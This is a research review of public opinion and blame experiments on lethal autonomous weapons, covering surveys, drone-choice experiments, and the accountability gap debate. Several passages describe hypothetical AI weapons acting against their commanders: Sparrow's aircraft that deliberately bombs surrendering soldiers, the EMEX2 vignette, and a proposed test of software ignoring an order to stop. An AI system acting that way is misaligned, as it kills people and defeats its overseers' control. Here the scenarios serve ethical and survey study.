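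The fear of malice is almost the reverse of the fear of a rogue machine, because the weapon obeys someone with bad intentions. The commenters had just read about a superintelligence overthrowing humanity, yet many wrote about human misuse and unreliable technology. Bode and colleagues conclude that the Terminator image may be less influential than is widely assumed. They read the comments closely but did no statistical analysis, so their evidence can't establish how much more common one fear is than another.

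The survey also asked whether portrayals in popular culture had influenced people's thinking on whether to regulate such technology. In India 57% said yes, as did 51% in the United States and 39% in France, while 51% of Japanese respondents were unsure. It is hard for people to judge what has influenced them, and the answers don't show how much the portrayals mattered to those who said yes.

When Bode and colleagues asked for an explanation, 42% of people in the United States, 50% in India, 58% in France and 76% in Japan answered "I don't know". Another 15% of Indian answers were unusable, including text pasted from websites and some apparently written by AI. Most people who gave an explanation favoured regulation without mentioning a film. A few drew a direct connection between fiction and their views. One French viewer came to see the need for laws through the Swedish television series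 *Real Humans*, in which households own humanlike robots. That series is mostly about living with robots, so even here the influence was not simply a fear of killing machines.

### Knowing the story without expecting it

People can have the Terminator in mind without thinking it will come true. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest about AI and robots in general, not weapons. Students described the worst future they could imagine, however unlikely, and in another part of the interview said what they expected to happen.

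Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without a prompt. Many first pictured a scene from *The Terminator*, and one said that it had influenced him although he had never seen it. Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them mentioned it anyway. Only two considered such films highly realistic. Most thought that the films exaggerated a real problem and that anything so extreme was a century or two away. One student first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection she did not expect events to go that way.

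This helps explain why a machine uprising can be a familiar and influential story in one survey and a rare reason for opposition in another. When Carpenter asked Americans to justify their view of a weapon, they gave reasons they were prepared to defend, and seldom mentioned a film plot. Since reminders and labels also failed to change opinion on average, fear of rogue machines inspired by films probably doesn't drive most opposition to autonomous weapons. That fear may matter more among science fiction fans, and it may add to the unease of people who have no firm opinion.

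Films could also work less directly, by teaching people that machines are heartless. One of Carpenter's respondents objected that "A machine has no remorse", which echoes a character's warning in the first *Terminator* film that the robot feels no pity, remorse or fear. A coder would reasonably file that comment under moral conscience, and we could not tell from the comment or the code whether the idea came from a film. Films are not the only source of such images. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that Americans who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as social progress, and also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box, a source of harms that nobody can take back.

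Carpenter's respondents wrote in 2013, when few people had used anything they would call AI. Vicsek and Pinter held half of their interviews with students before ChatGPT was released and half after, and the students interviewed later relied less on films and more on their own experience. Using a chatbot made the films look exaggerated to some of them. Others thought that if a machine could already talk so fluently, the films might have been partly right.

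## Experiments that change how well the weapon performs

Survey experiments test what would change people's minds, which their stated reasons don't show. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read different versions of a text and compare their answers, so a large gap between groups almost certainly comes from the text. These experiments have found that support for autonomous weapons rises steeply when people read that the weapon is more accurate or more useful than the alternative. In the most detailed one, though, about a third of respondents still preferred a human pilot who was more likely to hit civilians.

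### Weapons that work better or protect troops

In 2016 Horowitz ran an early experiment, which Carpenter criticised for giving people scenarios. One group answered a question much like Carpenter's with no further context, and 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure, according to Carpenter's post on Duck of Minerva. Other groups first read about the circumstances. Some read that the weapons would protect American troops, and some that others were already developing them. Horowitz says he also told some people that the weapons were more effective than other options, and told others that they were not.

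Support for autonomous weapons depended a good deal on their described purpose and effectiveness. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, reports that 61% supported the weapons when they were protective and more effective than the alternatives, compared with 41% when they were for attack and no more effective. The lower figure is slightly above the 38% in the group that read no scenario, so the less favorable description did not reduce support.

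Horowitz used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the public. He is reassured that his baseline showed more opposition than support, as Carpenter's representative survey had. But only 26% of Carpenter's respondents were in favour, and Horowitz's were more supportive from the start. The comparison between his groups is still valid, but 61% is a poor estimate of what the American public as a whole would say.

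### What a changed answer measures

Carpenter did not dispute that the prompts changed people's answers, but she thought Horowitz had measured when people will set aside a moral concern for practical reasons, not the concern itself. Someone who would lie to save a friend may still think that lying is wrong. Her own comparison was with polls on torture that describe a ticking bomb and stipulate that torture will work. Such questions persuade some respondents, yet most Americans opposed torture throughout the Bush administration. In a comment under Horowitz's reply, she wrote that his questions asked people to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer".

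She also thought the design was one-sided. Her 2013 respondents had worried about civilian deaths, robots going haywire and wars that would start too easily, but Horowitz included none of these concerns in his scenarios. She wrote that if she had primed people with weapons that "turned on their masters", he would have been the first to complain.

Horowitz conceded that he had not tested a version in which the weapon was definitely worse than the alternatives. He left it out because Carpenter had already shown that most people opposed the weapons, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was. He strongly suspected that a worse weapon would lose support. He added that if the favourable prompts had changed nothing, that would have been especially strong evidence of how much the public opposed the weapons. He also denied trying to measure the public conscience. He claimed that opinion is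 still too changeable for anyone to conclude from public opposition that the weapons violate the Martens Clause.

In a longer version of the reply, Horowitz questions Carpenter's distinction between moral and practical reasons. He argues that weighing costs and benefits can be a way of reaching a moral conclusion, unless the clause rests on a view of ethics that excludes consequences. Protecting civilians is hard to classify as a moral or practical reason, since some people value it for its own sake and others because it makes a war look legitimate.

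The torture comparison helps Carpenter less than she suggests. Most Americans opposed torture even in scenarios that favoured it, whereas 61% of Horowitz's respondents supported autonomous weapons in the most favourable version of his experiment. Carpenter cites 50% who remained strongly opposed after his prompts, but that figure can't describe this version, in which at most 39% could have been opposed. Still, few norms would survive if they had to withstand every such prompt. Horowitz modelled his experiment on research into Americans' willingness to use nuclear weapons. A reader of Carpenter's post recalled that in one scenario from that research, 39% preferred a nuclear strike on a laboratory in Syria that would kill 25,000 civilians to a conventional strike that would kill 100 but was half as likely to succeed.

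Horowitz's experiment can't distinguish between two kinds of opponent, because both would move from "oppose" to "support" when they read the favourable scenario. Some object only because the weapon seems useless or dangerous, and drop the objection on learning otherwise. Others think that killing by machine is wrong, but that saving soldiers matters more. Horowitz later worked with Sarah Maxey on measuring the two separately.

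### When rivals are building the weapons

Researchers have done the most follow-up work on the prompt about other countries, perhaps because governments use the same argument. In August 2018 Brookings asked 2,000 American internet users whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare, and then whether they should be if adversaries were already developing them.

| Should AI be developed for warfare? | In general | If adversaries are developing it |
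|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 45% |
| No | 39% | 25% |
| Unsure | 32% | 30% |

The share answering "definitely no" also fell, from 27% to 16%, so the existence of a rival programme softened or reversed the view of about two in five of the firmest opponents. The undecided share barely changed. In the second case, 51% of men supported development, compared with 39% of women.

Brookings asked the same respondents both questions, one straight after the other, instead of dividing them at random. This may have prompted people to reconsider an answer they had just given. "AI technologies for warfare" also covers much more than autonomous weapons, and could include software that plans supply convoys. Support for a weapon that picks its own targets would probably start lower.

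The preprint *AI on the Battlefield?* (2025) deals with both problems. It surveyed 2,500 Americans about lethal autonomous weapons in particular, and varied what respondents learned about other countries. Support for developing the weapons rose when people read that other countries were already doing so, whether those countries were rivals or allies. The researchers conclude that security concerns can override opposition to weapons that many people regard as taboo. This fits the result for rivals better than the result for allies, whose weapons pose little threat. Learning that friendly democracies are building these weapons may reassure people that it is acceptable, or make them want to keep up.

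News of competitors did not change support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can therefore want their own country to build the weapons as long as others do and still want a treaty that binds everyone, which is a common position in arms control. So support for building a weapon can rise without support for restricting it falling.

The polls show a weaker effect than Horowitz described in a talk. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report of the talk in the student newspaper the Colgate Maroon-News, quotes him as saying that moral qualms "go away" once adversaries have the technology. In the Brookings survey, a quarter of respondents still said no after considering the adversary. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) measured Americans' support on a scale from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive). Support for autonomous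 weapons averaged 2.31 when national security was at stake and 2.03 otherwise. Both scores are below the midpoint of 2.5, so the appeal to security reduced the average respondent's opposition without reversing it.

The same research shows how much opinion can move without any prompt. *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies* reports two national surveys of about 1,000 people each, in which support for autonomous weapons fell from 40.7% in 2018 to 31% in 2020. Horowitz and colleagues saw no change in the technology over those two years that the general public would have noticed. They also found that people who knew more about AI were more favourable to driverless cars, robotic surgery and automated cyber defence, but not to autonomous weapons. If opposition came mainly from ignorance of what AI can do, knowledge should have reduced it here too. But familiarity with everyday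 software may not tell people much about weapons.

### Two drones over a village

Effectiveness and rivalry are reasons to want a weapon, while accuracy bears on one of the main reasons people give for opposing it. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka studied how accuracy affected the views of 999 American adults in June 2022. The title refers to algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a person's judgement to a machine's even when the machine does as well or better.

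Respondents read that their country had joined a United Nations task force against the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. Intelligence pointed to a training camp in a village, and the commander could strike it with one of two drones. A human pilot would control one and choose its target. A computer program would control the other and, once activated, choose the target "without further human input". Both drones would keep the UN's troops out of danger, but both might mistake civilians for insurgents. The researchers asked which drone the commander should use.

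The five groups read the same story with different endings:

- The control group learned nothing more about the risks.
- The "equal risk" group read that, according to data from earlier operations, both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents.
- The "equal risk and responsibility" group also read that officers in the chain of command had a duty to minimise the risk, and would be held to account if the strike unlawfully killed civilians.
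- The "unequal risk" group read that the remote-controlled drone was modestly more likely to make this mistake.
- The "highly unequal risk" group read that it was much more likely to do so.

The researchers kept the percentages low because a strike likely to kill many civilians might have seemed indiscriminate whichever drone carried it out. They drew partly on figures for American drone strikes, in which about one in eight of those killed was a civilian.

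In the control group, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. Rosendorf and colleagues report the other groups' results as odds ratios, which compare the odds in two groups. The odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who did not. In the control group of 216, about 16 people chose the drone and 200 did not, so the odds were 0.08. The odds in the equal-risk group were 2.01 times as high, which works out at 28 people who chose the drone and 174 who did not. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table, and the results reproduce the published significance levels.

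| Group | People | Chose the autonomous drone | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 216 | 7% | |
| Equal risk | 202 | 14% | 2.01 against control |
| Equal risk and responsibility | 189 | 16% | 1.22 against equal risk |
| Unequal risk | 188 | 62% | 10.24 against equal risk |
| Highly unequal risk | 204 | 67% | 1.24 against unequal risk |

The odds ratio of ten corresponds to a rise from 14% to 62% in the share of people who chose the autonomous drone, which is about four and a half times as many people, not ten times. That 48-point rise is very large for one line of text, and far larger than Horowitz's 20 points.

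When the drones were equally accurate, 86% of people wanted the human pilot. Nearly half of the sample switched when the autonomous drone was modestly more accurate, but hardly anyone else did when its advantage was much bigger. The five-point difference between the last two groups is small enough to be chance. If people had been weighing civilian lives against the wrongness of killing by machine, a bigger saving in lives should have outweighed stronger objections and persuaded more of them. Many respondents may instead have had a mild preference for a human pilot, which they followed when the drones were equally safe for civilians and dropped when one was safer by any margin.

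In the last group, 33% still chose the remote-controlled drone after reading that it was much more likely to hit civilians by mistake. Some of them must hold a principled objection to autonomous weapons, or something close to it. Others may have disbelieved the figures or skimmed past them. Rosendorf and colleagues asked respondents to recall the risk percentage and kept those who got it wrong, but the main result held without them.

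### How much of the aversion is fear of error

Rosendorf and colleagues suggest that beliefs about accidents could be a major cause of the initial aversion. They gave the control version, which didn't state the risk, to a separate sample of 300 Americans and asked them to guess the chance that each drone would misidentify a target. The average guesses were about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. Those who thought the autonomous drone relatively safer were more likely to choose it, with each percentage point in its favour multiplying the odds by 1.036. Closing the 18-point gap between the average guesses would therefore roughly double the odds.

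This also happened in the main experiment, where reading that the risks were equal doubled the odds of choosing the autonomous drone. But few people chose it to begin with, so the share rose only from 7% to 14%, and even this increase disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to match the population or excluded people who misremembered the risk. In the guessing survey too, people who thought the drones about equally risky still tended to prefer the remote-controlled one. Overestimating the machine's error rate therefore explains only a small part of why 93% chose the human pilot. The experiment is better evidence that greater accuracy would win people over than that fear of inaccuracy put them off.

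People's own explanations point more towards error. Respondents explained their choice in writing, and most of those in the control group who preferred the remote-controlled drone mentioned mistakes. They thought a human was more likely to tell civilians from "bad guys", or that AI was not yet advanced enough. Others gave reasons that better accuracy would not address, such as that killing "needs to be done by human hands" or that computers have no compassion. Rosendorf and colleagues found worries about judgement similar to those Carpenter had collected nine years earlier, but mistakes were more prominent in the newer study. Its scenario had just warned respondents that the strike might kill civilians by mistake, so this risk was fresh in their minds.

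The comparison with a piloted drone also explains why support was so much lower than in ordinary polls. Ipsos found 55% of Americans opposed to autonomous weapons in 2020–21, while 93% rejected one here. Many people who would tolerate an autonomous weapon would presumably still choose a pilot when one is available, so the 7% figure measures preference for the machine rather than willingness to accept it.

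### Accountable officers made no difference

More than half of the opponents in the Ipsos polls were concerned that autonomous weapons would be unaccountable. If that concern drove their opposition, a promise that officers would answer for civilian deaths should have reduced it. With the promise, 16% of people chose the autonomous drone, compared with 14% without it, a difference well within the range of chance. Rosendorf and colleagues repeated the comparison in a larger survey of 1,037 people and again found no effect.

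One explanation is that the promise did not convince people. In the larger survey, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by the autonomous drone, and 55% thought it would be harder to hold anyone morally responsible. People who had read about the accountable officers were no less likely to think so. The experiment therefore can't show what would have happened if the text had removed this worry.

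Two other results suggest that the worry about accountability was weak, at least in this scenario. People who thought accountability would be harder to establish were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who saw no difference. Only eight of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice. People seem to recognise an accountability gap when a survey raises it, but seldom think of it themselves. Other researchers have asked whom people blame after an autonomous weapon has killed civilians.

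### Measuring the dignity objection

No line of text can make a machine's decision to kill into a human one, so the researchers could not vary dignity as they varied risk. They measured how much each person cared about it, and checked whether those who cared more were less likely to choose the autonomous drone. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the 999 respondents answered a second survey. On a scale from 1 to 6 they said how far they agreed with three statements:

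- Even terrorists should be treated with dignity.
- Only humans should be allowed to kill other humans.
- An autonomous execution module in prisons would be a more serious violation of prisoners' dignity than existing methods.

The last statement followed a short story about a government considering such a device. Both concerned a machine killing someone outside war. Each person's score for "human dignity concern" was the average of their three answers.

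People with higher scores were less likely to choose the autonomous drone. This held after the researchers allowed for age, income, politics, attitudes to robots and approval of drone strikes, but not when they weighted the sample to match the population. Among people who had read that the remote-controlled drone was even modestly riskier for civilians, those with high and low scores did not differ significantly in their choice. Rosendorf and colleagues take this to mean that many people will put aside a concern about dignity when the machine is more accurate.

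The score is a rough measure of the dignity objection. The statement about terrorists has nothing to do with machines, and the one about who may kill comes close to repeating the choice between the drones. Somebody who is certain that only humans should kill, but thinks terrorists deserve no dignity, would score near the middle. An imprecise measure tends to make a link look weaker than it is, and splitting the sample by version makes a weak link even harder to detect. The lack of a significant difference in the riskier versions therefore doesn't establish that there was no difference.

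The survey of 1,037 people asked about dignity directly, and 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a program and being killed by a pilot. Nobody used the word "dignity" in their written explanations. Yet 41% said that killing by the program was less ethical. Few members of the public seem to share the philosophers' objection that the victim suffers an additional wrong, but many more believe that killing by machine is worse. Those who thought it less ethical were also more likely to choose the remote-controlled drone, while those who thought it less dignified were not. An experiment or poll that uses the word "dignity" will probably undercount people who object on principle.

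Rosendorf and colleagues then tested whether people's choices were related to eight possible differences between the drones. Three were: which drone people thought was less likely to hit civilians, which was more likely to accomplish the mission, and which killed in a more ethical way. Legal accountability, moral responsibility, dignity, cost and the worry that a drone would make leaders readier to use force were not related to their choices. The comparison included only about 160 people, so it could easily have missed weaker influences. But the ethical judgement still mattered when the analysis accounted for beliefs about accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that people object to autonomous weapons only because they expect mistakes.

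### Four countries and two kinds of enemy

All of these experiments took place in the United States, and the main one involved terrorists. That could matter, since Millar and Moon had warned that mentioning terrorism steers people's answers. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann tested this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The article appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in February 2026, according to *Dr. Ondřej Rosendorf*, a profile from his research institute, IFSH in Hamburg.

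According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk affected support in much the same way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or a state made no significant difference, so the earlier result was probably not due to the Boko Haram scenario. Respondents in China were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries.

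Polls show that opinion of the weapons differs widely between countries, but people may still react alike when they learn that a weapon is safer for civilians. *Beyond Killer Robots* also found that fully autonomous lethal weapons had the least support among the military uses of AI it asked about in all nine countries it covers.

### What a choice between two drones leaves out

Rosendorf and colleagues infer that the public will support autonomous weapons if they prove better than human operators at telling civilians from fighters, and that restrictions may therefore not last. Several features of the study's design make this inference less certain.

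The commander in the story is going to strike, and respondents who answered "neither" then had to pick a drone anyway. Someone who opposes all drone strikes, or would rather send soldiers to search the village, therefore still counts as preferring one of the two weapons. The drone questions also didn't cover what the law should be. A person who chooses the more accurate drone here may also want a treaty that bans it, for fear of what other governments would do with it. The preprint on rival countries found that support for building autonomous weapons can rise while support for limiting them stays the same.

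The story also presents the risk as a fact known from earlier operations, whereas real governments would have to persuade people of it while others contested the figures. Carpenter cites research on existing drones by the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who found that polls had inflated support by assuming that strikes were legal and effective. Support dropped when Kreps removed those assumptions, and dropped further when the questions allowed for civilian casualties. Support for a more accurate autonomous weapon could be just as sensitive to doubts about its accuracy.

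Ranking people's concerns by how far each text changed their answers is also risky. People who read the text about risk learned which drone would kill fewer innocent people, with numbers. The text about responsibility offered an assurance that many may have doubted, and the dignity concern came from a questionnaire, with no text to change it. If the researchers had described a court-martial that convicted a commander, accountability might have had a larger effect. The ranking also understates principled objections, because people who hold them don't change their answers when they learn how well a weapon performs. The 48-point jump attracts more attention than the third of people who never switched, but both are findings about why people oppose autonomous weapons.

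A final limit is that neither Horowitz nor Rosendorf and colleagues (2022) described a weapon that performed worse than the alternatives. In the 2022 experiment, support had little room to fall below 7%. But the experiments can't show how many supporters would abandon the weapons after a bad accident, which may be how most people eventually learn about the weapons' error rate.

### No test of disobedience or hacking

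Carpenter complained in 2016 that nobody had described robots going haywire to respondents, and ten years later that still seems to be true. Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, varied accounts of military operations and their outcomes. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, varied how much autonomy a weapon has, partly to study blame. *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”* varied several features at once, including the AI's precision and autonomy, across several uses.

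| Experiment | What differed between versions |
|---|---|
| Horowitz | Protection of troops, effectiveness, whether others were developing the weapons |
| *AI on the Battlefield?* | Whether rivals or allies were developing the weapons |
| Rosendorf and colleagues | Risk of hitting civilians, accountable officers |
| *Mind over Metal* | Risk of hitting the wrong target, type of enemy |
| Arai and Matsumoto | Military operation and its outcome |
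| Zwald and colleagues | Degree of autonomy |
| *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”* | Precision, degree of autonomy |

The list does not include a weapon that ignores its orders or one that an enemy takes over. Rosendorf and colleagues discuss the fear of "robots run amok", a phrase from Paul Scharre, who contrasts it with the hope that machines will be more reliable than people. They treat the fear as a belief that autonomous systems are prone to disastrous mistakes, and test it by changing the risk of hitting civilians. This is a sensible way to study error, but it does not cover a drone that correctly identifies an insurgent and attacks after its commander has called it back. One of their respondents preferred the remote-controlled drone because it was less likely "to perform unexpected actions", which could refer to misidentifying a target or to a machine acting on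 its own plans.

The experiment on trust comes closest to testing a fear of losing control. People were more willing to use AI when a human could override it, and they trusted and supported it more when it made fewer mistakes. But an override is useful against almost any failure. An operator could use it to stop a drone that had picked the wrong house, one steered by a hacker, or one pursuing its own aim, so people's preference for an override doesn't show which of these failures they had in mind.

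A better test would hold the harm constant and change the cause. Every group would read that the weapon had the same small chance of killing civilians, but one would learn that the deaths came from faulty sensors, another from enemy hackers, and a third from software that disregarded an order to stop. Lower support in the third group than in the others would show that disobedience worries people beyond the deaths it causes. Without such an experiment, the finding that accuracy affects opinion more than accountability or dignity does not extend to rogue machines.

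## Experiments on who is blamed when an autonomous weapon kills civilians

Telling Americans that officers would answer for civilian deaths did not make them more willing to use an autonomous drone. In other experiments, respondents were told about a strike that had killed the wrong people and asked who was responsible. They still held people responsible, but in one experiment they also blamed the machine, which no court can punish. In another, approval of the strike fell as the weapon became more autonomous, although respondents blamed the humans involved just as much. This last result is hard to explain if people oppose the weapons mainly because nobody will answer for the deaths.

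### The bombing of surrendering soldiers

Sparrow's 2007 argument for an accountability gap rests on a hypothetical war crime. An aircraft controlled by advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the machine does this deliberately and for bad reasons, not through error or a confused order. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it is avenging robots destroyed in battle. A human pilot who did the same would be charged with a war crime.

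Sparrow then asks whom to punish and finds an objection to each candidate. He relies on the principle that people deserve blame only for what they could control, which Kneer and Christen (2024) call the control principle in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. For example, a driver whose wheel comes off is not to blame for the crash if she drove carefully, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault.

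The programmer built a system that learns from experience, so it may make decisions that no programmer wrote or predicted. Sparrow compares blaming the programmer to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander sent the aircraft on a mission but did not order this attack and could not have foreseen it. The machine did decide to attack, but Sparrow thinks that only something that can be punished can be morally responsible. He understands punishment as suffering that a wrongdoer deserves, and a machine can't suffer. He concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible for the massacre. He also holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the enemy's deaths, so he argues that armies should not use such weapons.

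Sparrow's aircraft is far more independent than weapons now in service. A Harpy attacks whatever matches a description people gave it and never decides to take revenge. But according to Kneer and Christen, some philosophers see the same problem in systems that do not learn, because software can be too complex or opaque for its users to predict. The ICRC's example of a weapon striking a civilian bus is closer to this kind of gap than to Sparrow's.

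*Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the philosophical debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading moral theories can assign to people and how much strong intuitions suggest somebody should bear. Sparrow's argument is about the theories, while experiments can show what the public's intuitions are.

### Whether commanders already answer for it

The usual reply is that armies already hold officers responsible for things they did not personally do. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Rosendorf and colleagues, summarises two versions of this argument. Michael Schmitt argues that a programmer who designed the weapon, or a commander who chose when to launch it, would be accountable for an atrocity if they had disregarded the law of war. Marcus Schulzke points out that human soldiers are autonomous too, but their superiors constrain them through orders and supervision and share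 responsibility for what they do. He argues that commanders and programmers would likewise be responsible for an autonomous weapon if they had failed to do what was necessary to prevent the harm.

This reply works best when somebody has been careless. A general who sends an untested weapon to a place where troops are surrendering has failed in a duty, even if he didn't want anyone to die. The reply works less well if he took every reasonable precaution and the weapon killed the surrendering troops anyway. A human pilot who disobeys a careful general can be punished, but when a machine does the same, command responsibility may leave nobody to punish.

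*Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) distinguishes causing a harm from being legally responsible for it. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon helps to cause the attack, but a conviction also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, which are hard to prove when the weapon behaved unpredictably. Leveringhaus argues that launching an unpredictable weapon is itself a choice to put people at risk. This suggests that prosecutors could argue recklessness, but they would need to show that the commander knew how unpredictable the weapon was.

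*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter, puts the duty on commanders before the strike instead of looking for a culprit afterwards. It rejects both a ban on military AI and attempts to write ethics for machines, and calls on armed forces to reassert the "inalienable responsibilities of human command". Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, it holds that leaders who order even justified killing carry a moral burden they cannot hand to anyone else. The proposal gives officers a way to think about their role, but it would not help a court decide whether to convict a careful general.

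Other philosophers accept that responsibility gaps can open but deny that a ban follows. According to Kneer and Christen, some hold that a technology's benefits can outweigh its gaps. *Just War and Robots' Killings* instead agrees with Sparrow that saving the most lives does not settle what is permissible in war, and develops an account of responsibility for technology on which it can still be permissible for robots to kill.

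### Sparrow's case in three countries

These arguments concern who deserves blame, but the public may blame people who do not deserve it. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that people want somebody punished whenever an agent causes harm. When nobody deserves punishment, that desire goes unmet, which Danaher calls a retribution gap. People might then blame a programmer who had taken every precaution. They might also blame the robot and excuse a careless commander, and a manufacturer could encourage them to do so. Danaher thought such cases could weaken trust in the rule of law if they became common.

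To test how people assign blame, Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's case into a short story. They recruited 398 people online and kept 307 after removing those who failed an attention test, rushed through the story or were not native speakers of their country's language. Of the 307, 103 were in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany.

In the story, General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot drops a bomb on a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Respondents read, at random, that the pilot was either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths, first causally and then morally.

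Respondents found the bombing about equally wrong whether an AI or a human pilot flew the aircraft. They held the AI less morally responsible than the human pilot but did not excuse it. Its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the midpoint in Japan. Respondents held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. The table gives the size of these differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. With a d of 0.7, a randomly chosen reader of the AI version would rate the general more responsible than a randomly chosen reader of the human version about 69% of the time.

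| Difference in moral responsibility | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot rated above AI pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General rated higher for sending the AI than for sending the human | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The average rating for the pilot and the general together did not differ significantly between the two versions. People therefore assigned about as much responsibility in total when a machine committed the crime, but divided it differently. American and German respondents clearly held the general responsible only when the pilot was an AI, while Japanese respondents held him responsible in both cases.

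Sparrow had assumed that people would "baulk" at holding a machine morally responsible, but these respondents did not. Kneer and Christen think this should worry every side of the debate, since hardly any philosopher believes that a machine deserves blame. People who direct some of their anger at the machine may demand less from those who built or launched it. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues (2022) in which superiors escaped punishment more easily if they had delegated a task to a machine than to a person.

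Their result for the general is less worrying than they suggest. They write that people partly excuse those higher in the chain of command when an AI is involved, but respondents blamed the general more for sending the AI. Respondents did blame him less than they blamed a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself, but the general sent an aircraft to a factory, while the pilot killed prisoners. People would probably judge the two men differently even if no AI were involved.

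Several features of the study may have raised the machine's share of the blame. The story described EMEX2 as able to make its own decisions, and the questions invited people to rate its responsibility as they would a person's. Kneer and Christen asked about causal responsibility first, so that people would not use the moral question just to say that the machine had caused the deaths, and the answers to the two questions did differ. Respondents may have imagined that the machine acted out of malice, or may have used the language of blame without believing that it has a mind. Kneer and Christen did not ask whether anyone should be punished, so their study supports Danaher's claim about the desire for punishment only indirectly.

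EMEX2 was sent to bomb a factory but killed prisoners instead, much like a rogue machine. People rated this no more wrong than the same act by a disobedient man. Killing people who have surrendered may be so clearly wrong that the scale left little room for a difference. The experiment also did not ask whether anyone should use such weapons, so it can't show how much fear of rogue machines contributes to opposition.

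### Blame for civilian deaths

Experiments on strikes that kill civilians describe something closer to the ordinary failures that critics expect. In *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments*, published in May 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked Americans about military strikes that had killed civilians, and varied how autonomous the weapon was. As autonomy increased, respondents approved less of the strike and thought it less ethical, but they blamed the commanders and operators to the same degree.

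Every version described a strike that had killed civilians, so lower approval can't simply reflect a belief that autonomous weapons are more likely to kill them. An accountability gap is also an unlikely explanation, because respondents blamed the humans just as much. The result fits better with a belief that killing by machine is wrong in itself, though respondents may also have thought it careless to use an autonomous weapon near civilians.

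By contrast, Zwald and colleagues found that people blamed a drone's operator less for a mistake that killed civilians as the machine's autonomy increased. Their three survey experiments used a representative sample of Americans and varied the balance between human and machine control of the weapon from one extreme to the other. This result is closer to what critics of autonomous weapons fear, which is that the person nearest to the strike will escape blame as machines gain autonomy.

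In the same experiments, trust in the weapon's reliability hardly changed with autonomy, but interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another, declined. The reliability result fits poorly with the survey in which Americans guessed that an autonomous drone would make more mistakes than a piloted one. Asking for a separate guess about each drone may prompt people to think of a difference they would not otherwise have considered. If Zwald and colleagues are right, some of the unease about autonomous weapons is not about accuracy.

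McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, also found that people blamed soldiers less when they had handed their duties to autonomous robots than when they caused the harm themselves. The less a soldier was involved in the harm, or knew about the programming behind it, the more respondents shifted blame to others. The same happened with drivers and driverless cars.

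| Experiment | Harm | What happened to blame as the machine did more |
|---|---|---|
| Kneer and Christen | Deliberate bombing of surrendering soldiers | The general received more, and the AI received less than a human pilot |
| *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* | Civilians killed in a strike | No change for commanders and operators |
| Zwald and colleagues | Civilians killed by mistake | The operator received less |
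| McManus and colleagues | Harm by a soldier or a robot soldier | The soldier received less |

Most of these results make sense if people divide blame according to what each person did. An operator who only supervises has done less than one who picks the target. A general who sends an autonomous weapon has made a riskier choice than one who sends an experienced pilot, and has nobody else to share the blame with. The exception is the 2022 finding that operators received the same blame regardless of autonomy. A survey can miss a modest change, so that finding is weaker evidence than a measured decline, especially since two other teams found one. Operators therefore probably receive less blame, while the evidence that commanders receive more comes mainly from one study of 307 people.

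A rule that names the operator as the responsible person would conflict with how most of these respondents assigned blame, unless the operator had real power to stop the attack. Naming the commander who chose the weapon would match their judgments better.

### Why a common worry changed so few choices

More than half of the people who opposed autonomous weapons in the Ipsos polls were concerned that the weapons would be unaccountable, but promising that officers would be accountable had no detectable effect on which drone people chose.

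People may assume that someone will be held accountable for the deaths whatever the weapon, so they learn nothing from the promise of accountability. The blame experiments give this some support, since respondents held a general responsible without being prompted. Alternatively, people may expect nobody to be punished for strikes by human pilots either, in which case accountability would give them no reason to prefer pilots or autonomous drones.

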